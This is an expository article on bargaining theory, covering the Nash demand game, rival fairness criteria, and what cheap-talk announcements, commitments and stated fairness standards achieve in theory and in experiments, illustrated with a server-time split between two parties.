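# Announcing demands, limits and fairness standards before bargaining

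## Incompatible demands and what can be said before bargaining

Two or more parties bargain when several agreements would leave all of them better off but they disagree about which to choose. The formal study of bargaining goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which defined the subject as a situation where two people can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Examples include wage talks, tariff negotiations, out-of-court settlements and deals between software agents that trade on behalf of their owners. If the parties make incompatible demands, which together exceed what is available, they can lose the whole gain from a deal. Even parties who are trying to be fair can make incompatible demands, because there is more than one respectable idea of a fair share.

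A party can try to prevent the loss by disclosing, before anyone makes a demand, what it will ask for, what it would accept, or what standard of fairness it uses. Whether this helps depends on what the party discloses and whether the disclosure is binding.

### The bargaining problem and the demand game

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, builds the standard model from the set of payoff pairs that the parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. An agreement needs both parties, so either can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative gives one party more without giving the other less. From here on, a bargaining problem means a situation with several mutually beneficial outcomes that the parties rank differently.

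Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units of server time to divide. Ana can use all of it, but Ben can use at most 60 units. Each of them values every unit they can use equally. Without a deal both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Pareto-optimal splits are those that use all 100 units, ranging from 40 for Ana and 60 for Ben to 100 for Ana and none for Ben. Giving Ana 30 and Ben 50 is not Pareto-optimal because it leaves 20 units unused.

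*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to predict what rational people would do here. A theorist can list general properties that a solution should have and look for the outcome that satisfies them all, or model the negotiation as a game in which each side chooses separately. In the Nash demand game, which takes the second approach, Ana and Ben each name a number of units at the same time. If both demands can be met, each person gets what they named. Otherwise, both get the disagreement point.

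Suppose Ben is going to name 45. Ana's best reply is 55, which she then gets. If she named less, she would get less, and if she named more, the total would exceed 100 and she would get nothing. For the same reason, Ben's best reply to 55 is 45. Neither can gain by changing only their own number, so this pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works if Ben names 20 or 60, so every exact division of the 100 units that respects Ben's limit is an equilibrium. The players therefore can't work out what to ask for just from knowing that they are both rational.

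Players who randomise can make incompatible demands even in equilibrium. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that the game also has equilibria in which both players mix between, say, 30 and 70 per cent of the pie. For these demands, the probabilities work out to 3/7 for asking for 30 and 4/7 for asking for 70. Asking for 30 always succeeds. Asking for 70 succeeds only when the other player asks for 30, so it also yields 30 on average. Both players are therefore replying optimally, yet about a third of the time (16/49) they both ask for 70 and clash. On Rasmusen's account, an even split stands out only because it is symmetric or because it is a focal point, an answer that people expect each other to notice.

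Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, reached the same difficulty by thinking about retreat. He wrote that "there is no resting place" because, for any deal both sides prefer to no deal, at least one side would have settled for less rather than lose it, and the other side knows this.

Theorists have found ways to derive a single split, but each requires extra detail about the procedure. In Nash's own approach, as Kıbrıs describes it, incompatible demands lead to disagreement only with some probability, and as that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the split with the largest product of gains. A game of alternating offers leads to the same split when both players are very patient. However, *Nash's demand game and resource-allocation* finds that several economically plausible disturbances to the resource being divided, rather than to the payoffs, can fail to rule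 out any efficient split. Kıbrıs also cites a procedure by the economist Hervé Moulin that leads to a different criterion. The selected split therefore depends on the procedure, and two agents built by people who have never spoken may not share a procedure.

Language models seem to avoid incompatible demands in the plain demand game mostly by not asking for much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. When models played one another, demands clustered between 0.32 and 0.51 of the total, and the models that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less than the others. Demands that low are usually compatible, but they can leave part of the total unclaimed. If two agents each ask for 40 per cent, neither gets the remaining fifth. In the usual version of the game, both players can use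 everything and half is the obvious share, but Ben's limit means there is no such obvious share here.

### Four criteria and why they differ

A fairness criterion is a rule that picks one outcome from a bargaining problem. The Nash criterion picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben that is 50 each, with a product of 2,500. Giving Ben his full 60 would lower the product to 2,400.

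In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a rival to Nash's solution from different axioms. Their criterion makes each side's gain proportional to the largest gain it could have had. Ana's largest possible gain is 100 and Ben's is 60, so their shares *a* and *b* must satisfy *a*/100 = *b*/60 and *a* + *b* = 100. Ana therefore gets 62.5 and Ben gets 37.5, each 62.5 per cent of the largest possible gain for that side.

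Ana does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion and Ben under the Nash criterion. If each picks one of the two and demands the share it gives, they face this game (Ana's payoff first):

| | Ben demands 50 (Nash) | Ben demands 37.5 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana demands 62.5 (Kalai-Smorodinsky)** | 0, 0 | 62.5, 37.5 |
| **Ana demands 50 (Nash)** | 50, 50 | 50, 37.5 |

In the top left cell, each follows the criterion that favours them, their demands total 112.5, and both get nothing. In the bottom right cell, each adopts the other's criterion and 12.5 units go to waste, so mutual deference does not solve the problem. Randomising does not solve it either. In one equilibrium, Ana demands 62.5 a quarter of the time and Ben demands 50 a fifth of the time. They clash in only one round in twenty on average, but Ana averages 50 and Ben 37.5, the same as if both had given way.

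Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call the underlying conflict normative disagreement: each party follows a defensible fairness criterion, but the criteria differ. They considered companies that train negotiating agents separately and then release them to meet each other, and they observed the failure to cooperate in trained agents as well as in theory. Their smallest example has two ways to cooperate, one paying (4, 1) and the other (2, 2), and neither player gets anything if they fail to match. A different principle supports each of three choices. The (4, 1) outcome has the larger total, (2, 2) is better for whoever does worse, and a fair coin toss between them, which pays (3, 1.5) on average, has the largest product of payoffs.

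Not every stubborn demand qualifies, however. Stastny and colleagues compare two outcomes with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial criterion, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would select it, so a player who insists on it is just holding out for more. They also observe that all impartial criteria agree in symmetric problems if the players can toss a shared coin. The criteria can then differ only when something such as Ben's limit makes the problem asymmetric.

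The last two criteria on the usual list are the egalitarian and the utilitarian. The egalitarian criterion gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible, here 50 each. The utilitarian criterion picks the largest total, but it doesn't select a single split here because every split that uses all the server time totals 100. Kıbrıs mentions breaking such ties by taking the midpoint of the tied outcomes, which would give Ana 70 and Ben 30. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that theorists often do not count the utilitarian sum as a bargaining solution, because it can leave a party worse off than no deal would.

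All four criteria treat the parties alike, and all four pick Pareto-optimal outcomes, with one qualification for the egalitarian. Three other properties divide them.

| Criterion | Ana, Ben | Scale invariance | Contraction independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50, 50 | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5, 37.5 | yes | no | limited |
| Egalitarian | 50, 50 | no | yes | yes |
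| Utilitarian | any full split | no | yes | no |

Scale invariance means that the split does not depend on the units in which a party measures its payoff. Suppose Ana starts counting two points for every unit of server time. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky splits do not change, but the utilitarian criterion now gives her all 100 units. The egalitarian criterion equalises points, so Ben gets his maximum of 60 units, Ana gets 30, and ten lie idle because giving them to her would break the equality. Kıbrıs credits the egalitarian rule with only a weak form of Pareto-optimality, which allows this waste. Stastny and colleagues restrict the rule to Pareto-optimal outcomes, so their version gives Ana the idle ten. Anyone who uses the utilitarian or egalitarian criterion assumes that one person's payoff can be compared with another's.

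Ana and Ben's underlying disagreement is about contraction independence, the property that if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stands. Without Ben's limit, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion would give 50 and 50. The limit removes only outcomes in which Ben gets more than 60, so 50 and 50 is still available. Nash defended the property by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to rule out other bargains without reopening it. On his criterion, Ben still gets 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the property. Their criterion takes into account Ben's best possible gain, and because the limit lowers that from 100 to 60, his share drops too.

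Monotonicity concerns the opposite change, in which new outcomes become available. Its strong form requires that nobody lose as a result. If Ben upgrades his software and can now use all 100 units, Ana falls from 62.5 to 50 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, though every earlier outcome is still possible. Her loss shows that the criterion satisfies only the limited form Kıbrıs gives, in which a party cannot lose as long as the other's best possible gain is unchanged, although Stastny and colleagues list it as monotonic without qualification. The Nash criterion does not satisfy even this limited form. If the available payoffs form the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), it picks 75 each. If the region expands so that its corners are (0, 0), (0, 100), (100, 70) and (100, 0), it picks (100, 70). The second party loses 5, even though more outcomes are available and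 both parties' best possible gains are still 100.

More careful thought would not end this argument. According to the theorems Kıbrıs sets out, the Nash criterion is the only one that combines Pareto-optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion is the only one that combines the first three with the limited form of monotonicity. No rule has all five properties, so Ana and Ben can both reason correctly and still make demands that total 12.5 units more than is available.

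### What a party can disclose, and how firmly

Ana could tell Ben her intended demand before they name their numbers. If she announces 62.5 and he believes her, his best reply is 37.5 and no server time is wasted. If he announces 50 at the same moment, they learn that their demands clash while they can still change them, but the two announcements give neither of them a reason to be the one who asks for less.

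Ana could instead declare an acceptance region, a set of outcomes (or of criteria) that she would accept. Suppose she will take any split that gives her at least 50, and Ben will take any that gives him at least 37.5. The regions overlap wherever Ana gets between 50 and 62.5, so a deal is within reach, although they still have to agree on how to divide the remaining 12.5 units. The risk is that only Ana declares a wide region, in which case Ben can ask for 50 and expect to get it. The edge of a declared region need not be the party's reservation value, the least it would accept rather than walk away. Ana's reservation value is barely above zero because she has nothing to fall back on.

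Ana could instead announce her fairness criterion. Ben can work out 62.5 from that, and he also learns what she would ask for if the facts changed. If his limit turns out to be 80 rather than 60, the same criterion gives her about 55.6, and the gap between their demands shrinks from 12.5 units to 5.6. Announced criteria can also be used in a reconciliation rule, a procedure fixed in advance that turns two different criteria into one outcome. Bare numbers are harder to use this way. But Ana may have chosen her criterion for the number it produces, and Ben cannot tell from a single announcement.

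Any of these disclosures can be cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds no one and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still matter, because a listener who believes one acts on it, and that affects payoffs. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and does not know how able an applicant, Sally, is. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, the employer can ask her. But if she wants it either way because it pays better, her answer carries no information.

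Ana's announcement of 62.5 falls in between. If Ben believes it and lowers his demand to 37.5, demanding 62.5 is her best move, so the announcement is not empty. But she would want him to believe it even if she were ready to settle for 50, and he knows that. Ben could also ignore everything she says, and then it doesn't matter what she says. Farrell and Rabin show that this is always an equilibrium, though they find it implausible between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found that in games with conflicts like this one, cheap talk brings partial coordination but cannot make it complete if there is even a small amount of conflict.

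A commitment is stronger because it restricts the party's own later choices in a way the other side can believe. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and a seller who sees the bet does best to accept $16,000. Schelling observed that a party gains the same power by bargaining through an agent whose instructions are visible and hard to change. If Ana sends a program that will demand 62.5 whatever happens, and Ben can read the code, he should ask for 37.5.

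He should also ask for 5 if the code demands 95. Commitment works as well for unfair demands as for fair ones, and the advantage of being first gives each player a reason to race to commit. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) argue that if one player can commit to hold out for some share, the other can do no better than commit to hold out for the rest. Since this is true of any share, the demand game is indeterminate again. They doubt that people can often make genuine commitments of this kind, since an opponent can dismiss a "final offer" that its maker would not want to enforce. It is less clear how far this doubt applies to an agent whose code the other side can inspect.

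The effect of a commitment also depends on what the party commits to. If Ana binds herself to refuse anything below 62.5, Ben has to give way. If she binds herself to accept anything from 50 up, he can safely demand 50, and she has given up her bargaining power to ensure a deal. Binding herself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion works like the first commitment in this problem, but it would put her at a disadvantage in another where she was the party with the limit. And if Ben has bound himself to the Nash criterion before her message arrives, their demands again total 112.5 units, and neither can change position.

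## Telling the other side what you will demand

In the simplest kind of disclosure, Ana tells Ben what she intends to ask for without binding herself to it. She can still ask for something else, so Ben has to work out from her incentives whether she means it.

### When a statement of intent is believable

The problem is easier to see in a smaller game than the division of server time. Suppose Ana and Ben have two ready-made contracts in front of them, and a deal goes through only if both sign the same one. One contract is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and the other is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Each can insist on the contract they prefer, or yield and sign the one the other prefers (Ana's payoff first):

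| | Ben insists | Ben yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Ana yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Both outcomes in which exactly one side yields are Nash equilibria, and the players coordinate if they reach either one.

Suppose Ana says "I will insist". Farrell and Rabin describe two tests Ben could apply. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once she thought the listener believed it. Ana would want to insist, because Ben would yield and she would get 3. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If Ana secretly meant to yield, she would not want Ben to believe her. She would need him to insist, since two people who both yield sign different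 contracts and get nothing. "I will insist" passes both tests, so Farrell and Rabin consider it highly credible.

A message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to believe it. The rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag, but only 7 if both hunt rabbits.

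Economists disagree about whether the second test matters. Farrell argued in 1988 that a self-committing message deserves belief, because a speaker who is sure of being believed will do what the message says. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the message must also be self-signalling, or the listener learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin think the objection has merit but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

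Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, made the dispute precise. She assumed that a listener either ignores a message or takes it at face value, but never reads it as meaning the opposite. Suppose only Ana speaks in the contract game. If she plans to yield, she has no reason to say "I will insist", because the only effect it could have is to make Ben yield too, which she doesn't want. Ben therefore does better to believe her than to ignore her. Ana knows this, so she says "I will insist" and gets her preferred contract.

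The same reasoning fails in Lo's investment game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. The speaker gains whenever the listener invests, so she says "I will invest" whatever she plans to do. The listener learns nothing, and no outcome can be ruled out. Lo's result supports Aumann's view of what talk can guarantee, but it does not show that talk is useless.

In experiments, talk helps even when theory does not guarantee it. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that pairs in one set of stag hunts almost never reached the better outcome without communicating. They reached it 53 per cent of the time when one player could announce a plan and 90 per cent when both could. In those games, however, a player who took the safe option got the same payoff whatever the other did, so nobody stood to gain by misleading the other player. Kenneth Clark, Stephen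 Kay and Martin Sefton repeated the experiment with payoffs that gave players a reason to mislead. People announced the efficient plan just as often, but their announcements were far less credible, which supports Aumann's objection.

*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) explains why talk helps in such games. The players in its model reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. A hunter who is unsure how well the other has thought the game through is reassured to hear "I will hunt stag." In this model, both hunters go for the stag if they can talk and each reasons at least two steps ahead.

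Ana's announcement that she will ask for 62.5 units of server time is self-committing but not self-signalling. If she plans to ask for 50, she loses nothing by bluffing, and she can raise her demand if Ben believes her. In the contract game, a player who bluffs successfully and then yields gets nothing. Ben therefore has more reason to doubt an announced demand than an announced choice of contract.

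Even a message that passes both tests has no effect in the equilibrium where Ben ignores everything Ana says. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, because her messages may as well be unrelated to her plans. Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, notes that an arbitrarily small cost of sending messages would eliminate these equilibria, though the messages would then no longer strictly be cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin doubt these equilibria because people start from the usual meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

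### What simultaneous announcements achieve

In most negotiations both sides can talk, so Ana and Ben may both say "I will insist". Either message would be credible on its own, but together they don't settle who will give way. Farrell worked out in 1987 how much simultaneous announcements can achieve in such games.

Without talk, nothing distinguishes Ana's position from Ben's, so Farrell assumed that they behave alike. That excludes the equilibria in which one player always yields and leaves only the one in which both randomise. Suppose each insists with probability *p*. Insisting gives a player 3 if the other yields, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*). Yielding gives a player 1 if the other insists, so its expected payoff is *p*. A player randomises only if the two are equal, which gives *p* = 3/4 and an expected payoff of 0.75. The players coordinate in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5 per cent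 of cases. In another 56.25 per cent both insist, and in the rest both yield. Either contract would give each player more than 0.75, since even the one they like less gives them 1.

In the version with communication, the players make one round of simultaneous announcements before they sign. As Crawford describes the model, they believe a pair of announcements if it forms an equilibrium, which here means that exactly one player has said "yield". They ignore any other pair and randomise as before.

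Let *q* be the probability that a player announces "insist", and let *v* be what each player expects if the announcements do not fit together. Announcing "insist" pays 3 if the other announces "yield" and *v* otherwise, so it is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *qv*. Announcing "yield" pays 1 if the other announces "insist" and *v* otherwise, so it is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*v*. Setting the two equal gives

*q* = (3 − *v*) / (4 − 2*v*).

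With *v* = 0.75, *q* is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. Players announce "insist" more often than they would insist without communication, because they can still coordinate after their announcements clash. The announcements are compatible in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases. In the other 82 per cent, the players randomise and coordinate 37.5 per cent of the time. Overall, they coordinate in 48.75 per cent of cases, and each has an expected payoff of 0.975.

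A second round of announcements adds very little. In the first round, *v* is now 0.975 because another round follows. The players therefore open with "insist" 98.8 per cent of the time, and their first announcements are compatible in only 2.4 per cent of cases. Each player's expected payoff is 0.9997, and they coordinate in 49.98 per cent of cases. Further rounds bring the payoff closer to 1 and the coordination rate closer to 50 per cent. Players who know they have many rounds left announce "I will insist" in nearly all of them.

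A player's expected payoff can never reach 1. A player who randomises between the two announcements must expect the same from both, so her expected payoff equals what she would get by announcing "yield". That is either 1 or the fallback *v*, which is below 1, so the average is below 1. Since a coordinated pair gets 4 in total, or 2 each on average, a payoff just under 1 means that they coordinate just under half the time, and so lose about half the value of the deal even if they can talk endlessly.

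The model also depends on an assumption that does not hold in every bargaining problem. Farrell's example was two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that in this model a firm that stays out must earn more when its rival enters than when neither firm does. He calls this assumption crucial and unusual, since a firm that stays out would ordinarily earn the same either way. The assumption holds in the contract game, because a side that yields gains only if the other side insists.

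Announcing demands does not help in the demand game that Ana and Ben played with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares. If Ana asks for 50, she gets 50 whether Ben asks for 50 or for 37.5, so she can never do worse by announcing 62.5 than by announcing 50. Likewise, Ben can never do worse by announcing 50 than by announcing 37.5. If both announce the share they prefer, they learn nothing new and go back to randomising, which gives Ana 50 and Ben 37.5 on average, the same as without talk. Farrell listed bargaining under complete information among the uses of his analysis, but it applies when the two sides must settle on the same proposal, not when their demands only have to fit within the total.

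### What longer talk guarantees

In Farrell's game, each side gets close to 1 if the talk goes on long enough. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-game Communication*, proved a similar minimum for every two-player game in which both sides know the payoffs. If the players talk for a long time and their behaviour is in equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. Rabin rejected the strong form of two common beliefs about talk, that it leads players to a Nash equilibrium and that the equilibrium they reach is Pareto-efficient.

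The pair of payoffs that gives each side this minimum is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the contract game it is (1, 1), because Ana's worst efficient equilibrium is the contract that favours Ben, and Ben's is the one that favours Ana. Farrell and Rabin explain the guarantee by noting that either side can always give up and say "You choose". The other side then picks its favourite equilibrium, which is at least as good for the player who gave up as that player's own worst efficient equilibrium.

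The value of the guarantee depends on how many equilibria the game has. In the full demand game, every exact division of the server time is an efficient equilibrium, so the guarantee is only 40 units for Ana and nothing for Ben. Both could secure that much without announcing anything. Ana could ask for 40, which always fits because Ben cannot use more than 60.

Suppose instead that they have narrowed the choice to the Nash split and the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and must both choose the same one. Ana's worst outcome is now 50 and Ben's is 37.5. If they tried to match by randomising without talking, they could expect only about 27.8 and 21.4, so the guarantee has become valuable. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, a companion paper by Rabin, models players who negotiate over only a focal set of equilibria and explores how such sets can make the outcome more efficient. The parties still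 have to agree on the shortlist, though, and each would like to leave out the other's favourite.

Rabin's guarantee also requires equilibrium, meaning that each player's beliefs about the other are correct. Suppose Ana and Ben are each convinced that the other will give in at the last moment. Both say "I will insist" in every round, then insist, and get nothing. Each acted sensibly given their beliefs and expected at least 1. Two agents whose designers have never met could easily hold such mistaken beliefs. Crawford's *Let's Talk It Over* (2017) replaces the equilibrium assumptions in Farrell's and Rabin's work with the assumption that players reason a limited number of steps ahead. It partly supports their account of how people use language but reaches very different conclusions about how well talk works, and it suggests that the "agreements" players reach are not a full meeting of minds.

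Jamison is more optimistic because he models conversation differently. His players can talk without limit. Each credible announcement shifts a running average of what the speaker seems to intend, and players avoid any way of talking if another would always do at least as well. They reach an efficient equilibrium, but the model allows any efficient outcome, so it does not predict which player will get their preferred one. Unlimited conversation is also a strong assumption when the deal loses value while the parties talk.

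### One speaker, two speakers or taking turns

If only one side can speak, the problem almost disappears. Lo argues that Ana will say "I will insist" and Ben will yield, so she gets 3 and he gets 1. This favours the speaker, but Ben's 1 is still more than the 0.75 he would expect in silence or the 0.975 he would expect after one round of simultaneous announcements, and slightly more than he could get from any number of rounds. In Farrell's model, a player gains nothing by answering back unless there is a real chance that the other will give way.

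If a coin toss decides who speaks, each side expects 2, twice the limit for simultaneous talk. Farrell and Rabin point out that the players could produce the coin toss by talking. Both say "odd" or "even" at the same time, then sign one contract if the words match and the other if they differ. A player who picks a word at random makes both contracts equally likely whatever the other says, so neither can bias the result. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this, because each is more likely to argue for the contract they prefer. The designers of two bargaining programs could build the procedure in, but they would have to agree on it beforehand.

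Players can also take turns making announcements. Santos (1991) replaced Farrell's simultaneous announcements with sequential ones in a dissertation, and returned to the subject in *Alternating-Announcements Cheap Talk* (2000). In the contract game, suppose the players believe any two successive announcements that fit together and otherwise randomise. If Ana says "I will insist" and Ben has the last word, he can say "I will yield" and get 1, or say "I will insist" and expect 0.75 from the randomising that follows, so he yields. If Ana can reply once more, the roles reverse. Ben insists, and Ana yields because she also prefers 1 to 0.75.

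In both cases the players coordinate fully, and the player with the last word does worse. This works only if both know which announcement will be last. If either can add one more message, each will wait for the other to give up, as in Farrell's model.

Who speaks first matters here even though the announcements are not binding. A binding announcement gives the first speaker a stronger advantage, because the speaker cannot take it back when the listener objects.

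### What people do when they can talk

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, ran the standard experiment. Pairs of people played a single symmetric battle of the sexes under one of four conditions: no talk, one message from one player, one round of messages from both players, or three rounds of messages from both. A message could only state which action the sender planned to take, and nobody had to keep to it. Crawford's survey gives the coordination rates from this experiment and from follow-up work by the same team. The table sets them beside the theoretical rates for payoffs of 3 and 1:

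| Talk before the game | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 41% |
| Both announce, one round | 48.75% | 55% |
| Both announce, three rounds | just under 50% | 63% |
| One side announces | 100% | 95% |

*Communication in Games*, a more recent survey by Agranov, gives 48 per cent rather than 41 for play without talk, which would make the gain from one round of two-way talk even smaller. Both surveys rank one-way talk first, one round of two-way talk well behind it and silence last. Crawford considers the results very close to what Farrell's work predicts. However, the extra rounds helped people more than the model predicts, since its players gain almost nothing after the first round.

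One-way talk worked by favouring the speaker. According to Ellingsen and Östling, only 2 per cent of speakers announced that they would yield, and Crawford notes that pairs who coordinated almost always did so on the speaker's preferred outcome. At payoffs of 3 and 1, a listener would average a little under 1, while players in the two-way conditions would average 1.10 after one round and 1.26 after three. Listeners would therefore earn less than under two-way talk. The theory predicts no such loss, but real people coordinate more often in two-way talk than it predicts. A player who did not know in advance which role they would have should still prefer one-way talk, under which they would average about 1.9.

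A player who expects to win without talking may prefer silence. Ellingsen and Östling give the example of a player who reasons three steps ahead and believes the other reasons two. If neither talks, this player expects the other to yield, for a payoff of 3. If a coin toss decides who speaks, the expected payoff is only 2. An agent that refuses to open a communication channel may therefore be confident, perhaps wrongly, that the other side will give way.

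A suggestion from outside can replace talk between the players if it treats them alike. In an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues that Crawford describes, the players could not talk, but the experimenters publicly recommended one of several equilibria. Coordination rose from 40 per cent to 98 per cent when they recommended an efficient, symmetric equilibrium, but was only 16 per cent when they recommended an unfair one.

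One-way talk does not achieve the 95 per cent rate in every conflict over shares. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich tested it in Chicken, a game in which the players get the largest total if both yield, but each gains by insisting if the other yields. Agranov reports that the players reached one of the equilibria 48 per cent of the time without talk and 53 per cent with it. The difference in incentives probably explains the lower rate. A speaker in Chicken who plans to yield still wants the listener to yield too, so "I will insist" is not self-signalling in this game.

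Ellingsen and Östling show that talk can even reduce average payoffs in Chicken. In a version of the contract game where each player gets 2.5 if both yield, one-way talk lowers the average payoff if fewer than a third of players reason exactly two steps ahead, because fewer pairs yield together and more reach outcomes in which one player gets 3 and the other 1. The demand game lies between the contract game and Chicken, since yielding gives the same payoff whatever the other side does. An announced demand may therefore work less well than the battle-of-the-sexes experiments suggest.

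When only one person can talk, that person can also end up with the whole gain. Agranov describes an experiment by Christoph Feldhaus and Julia Stauf in which at least one person in a group of three had to do a costly task or everyone would be worse off. One of the three could send a message beforehand, and the senders mostly said they would not volunteer. One of the other two then usually volunteered, so the group succeeded more often, but only the senders were better off.

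Most of these experiments restricted messages to the name of an action. Agranov therefore leaves open whether free conversation would do better when both sides know the payoffs but disagree about the outcome. *Demanding or Deferring?* (2019), by Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser, gives some evidence that richer messages help, though in a game with no conflict over which outcome was better. Free-form messages improved coordination because they conveyed an attitude as well as an intention, and players took both into account. A restricted format worked equally well when it had separate entries for attitude and intention, but not when it had only one entry. An agent that can say how firmly it holds to a demand may thus coordinate better than one that can only state the demand, though each side has a reason to overstate its firmness when interests conflict. When preferences are private, people can also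 misreport what they want, although about 80 per cent told the truth in an experiment by Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025).

Competition can change what an announced number means. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues let a sender promise a receiver some part of $10. If the receiver refused to play, both got $2. If the receiver accepted, the sender could divide the $10 in any way, whatever the promise. In a second version, two senders made promises to the same receiver, who could choose one of them or refuse both. The team ran both versions in a laboratory and online.

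With a single sender, the usual promise was $5. In the laboratory, the average promise rose from $4.90 to $5.90 when two senders competed, but the amounts senders handed over did not rise significantly. Receivers did not expect significantly more either, and they were no more willing to play. Lone senders rarely promised $6, and more than half of those who did gave nothing. The same promise was common among competing senders, fewer than a fifth of whom gave nothing after making it. Laboratory receivers who heard $6 from a competing sender most often expected $5, just as they did when a lone sender promised $5. Casella and colleagues sum this up as "6 is the new 5". The shift was weaker online, where receivers most often expected the amount promised.

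They explain the change by supposing that only some senders dislike lying. A lone honest sender has no reason to promise more than $5, because the receiver already accepts that. When two senders compete, one who promises $5 can lose to one who promises $6, so some honest senders raise their promises. Larger promises still arouse suspicion, and competing senders who promised $7 handed over about as little as lone senders who promised $6. These senders had complete control over the money, unlike parties who must agree on a split, so the experiment is better evidence of how people interpret numbers than of how they settle conflicting demands. It suggests that an agent that takes every announced number literally will misjudge partners who have learned to exaggerate, and that partners may distrust an agent that exaggerates when nobody else does.

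When people can bargain freely, they tend to talk about fairness. Crawford describes experiments by the economist Alvin Roth in which bargainers could say almost anything to each other. Their expectations converged on the one or two fairness norms that they could apply with the information they shared. Miguel Costa Gomes later reanalysed these results together with those of Cooper and colleagues. Assuming that people insist only on outcomes that are efficient and fair by one of these norms, he found that most of the results fit the limits on payoffs that Rabin's theory implies.

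## Announcing a fairness criterion and reconciling two different ones

Ana can also announce the principle behind her 62.5 units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have had. Unlike the number, the criterion applies to every problem that she and Ben face.

### What a criterion adds to a number

Suppose Ana announces the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion and Ben announces the Nash criterion, which picks the split with the largest product of gains. The table shows what each would claim at different values of Ben's limit, and how much their combined claims exceed the 100 units available.

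| Ben's limit | Ana's claim | Ben's claim | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71.4 | 40 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 66.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 62.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 55.6 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 100 (no limit) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Ana and Ben learn more by announcing criteria than by announcing numbers, which would show only that they disagree in this case. With the criteria, they can work out that they would agree if Ben had no limit and would be furthest apart if his limit were 50. They can also see what the dispute is about. Ben can have everything he can use and still leave Ana 40 units, but Ana can have everything she can use only if Ben gets nothing. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to an advantage held by one side. In this case, the Nash solution gives Ben 83 per cent of his best possible gain and Ana 50 per cent of hers,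 while the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion gives both 62.5 per cent.

Ben can also check whether Ana is following the criterion she named. If she asks for 62.5 both when his limit is 60 and when it is 80, she is not. He can learn much less from a single problem, as the game theorist Eric van Damme showed in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). His theorem covers all criteria with four properties: Pareto-optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that a party never loses when the other side becomes more averse to risk. In any one problem, the outcomes these criteria select form an unbroken range. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria both have the four properties, so for every share between 50 and 62.5, some criterion with all four gives Ana that share. She could decide to ask for 58 and find a criterion to justify it afterwards, but it is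 much harder to find one that gives her the number she wants in every problem.

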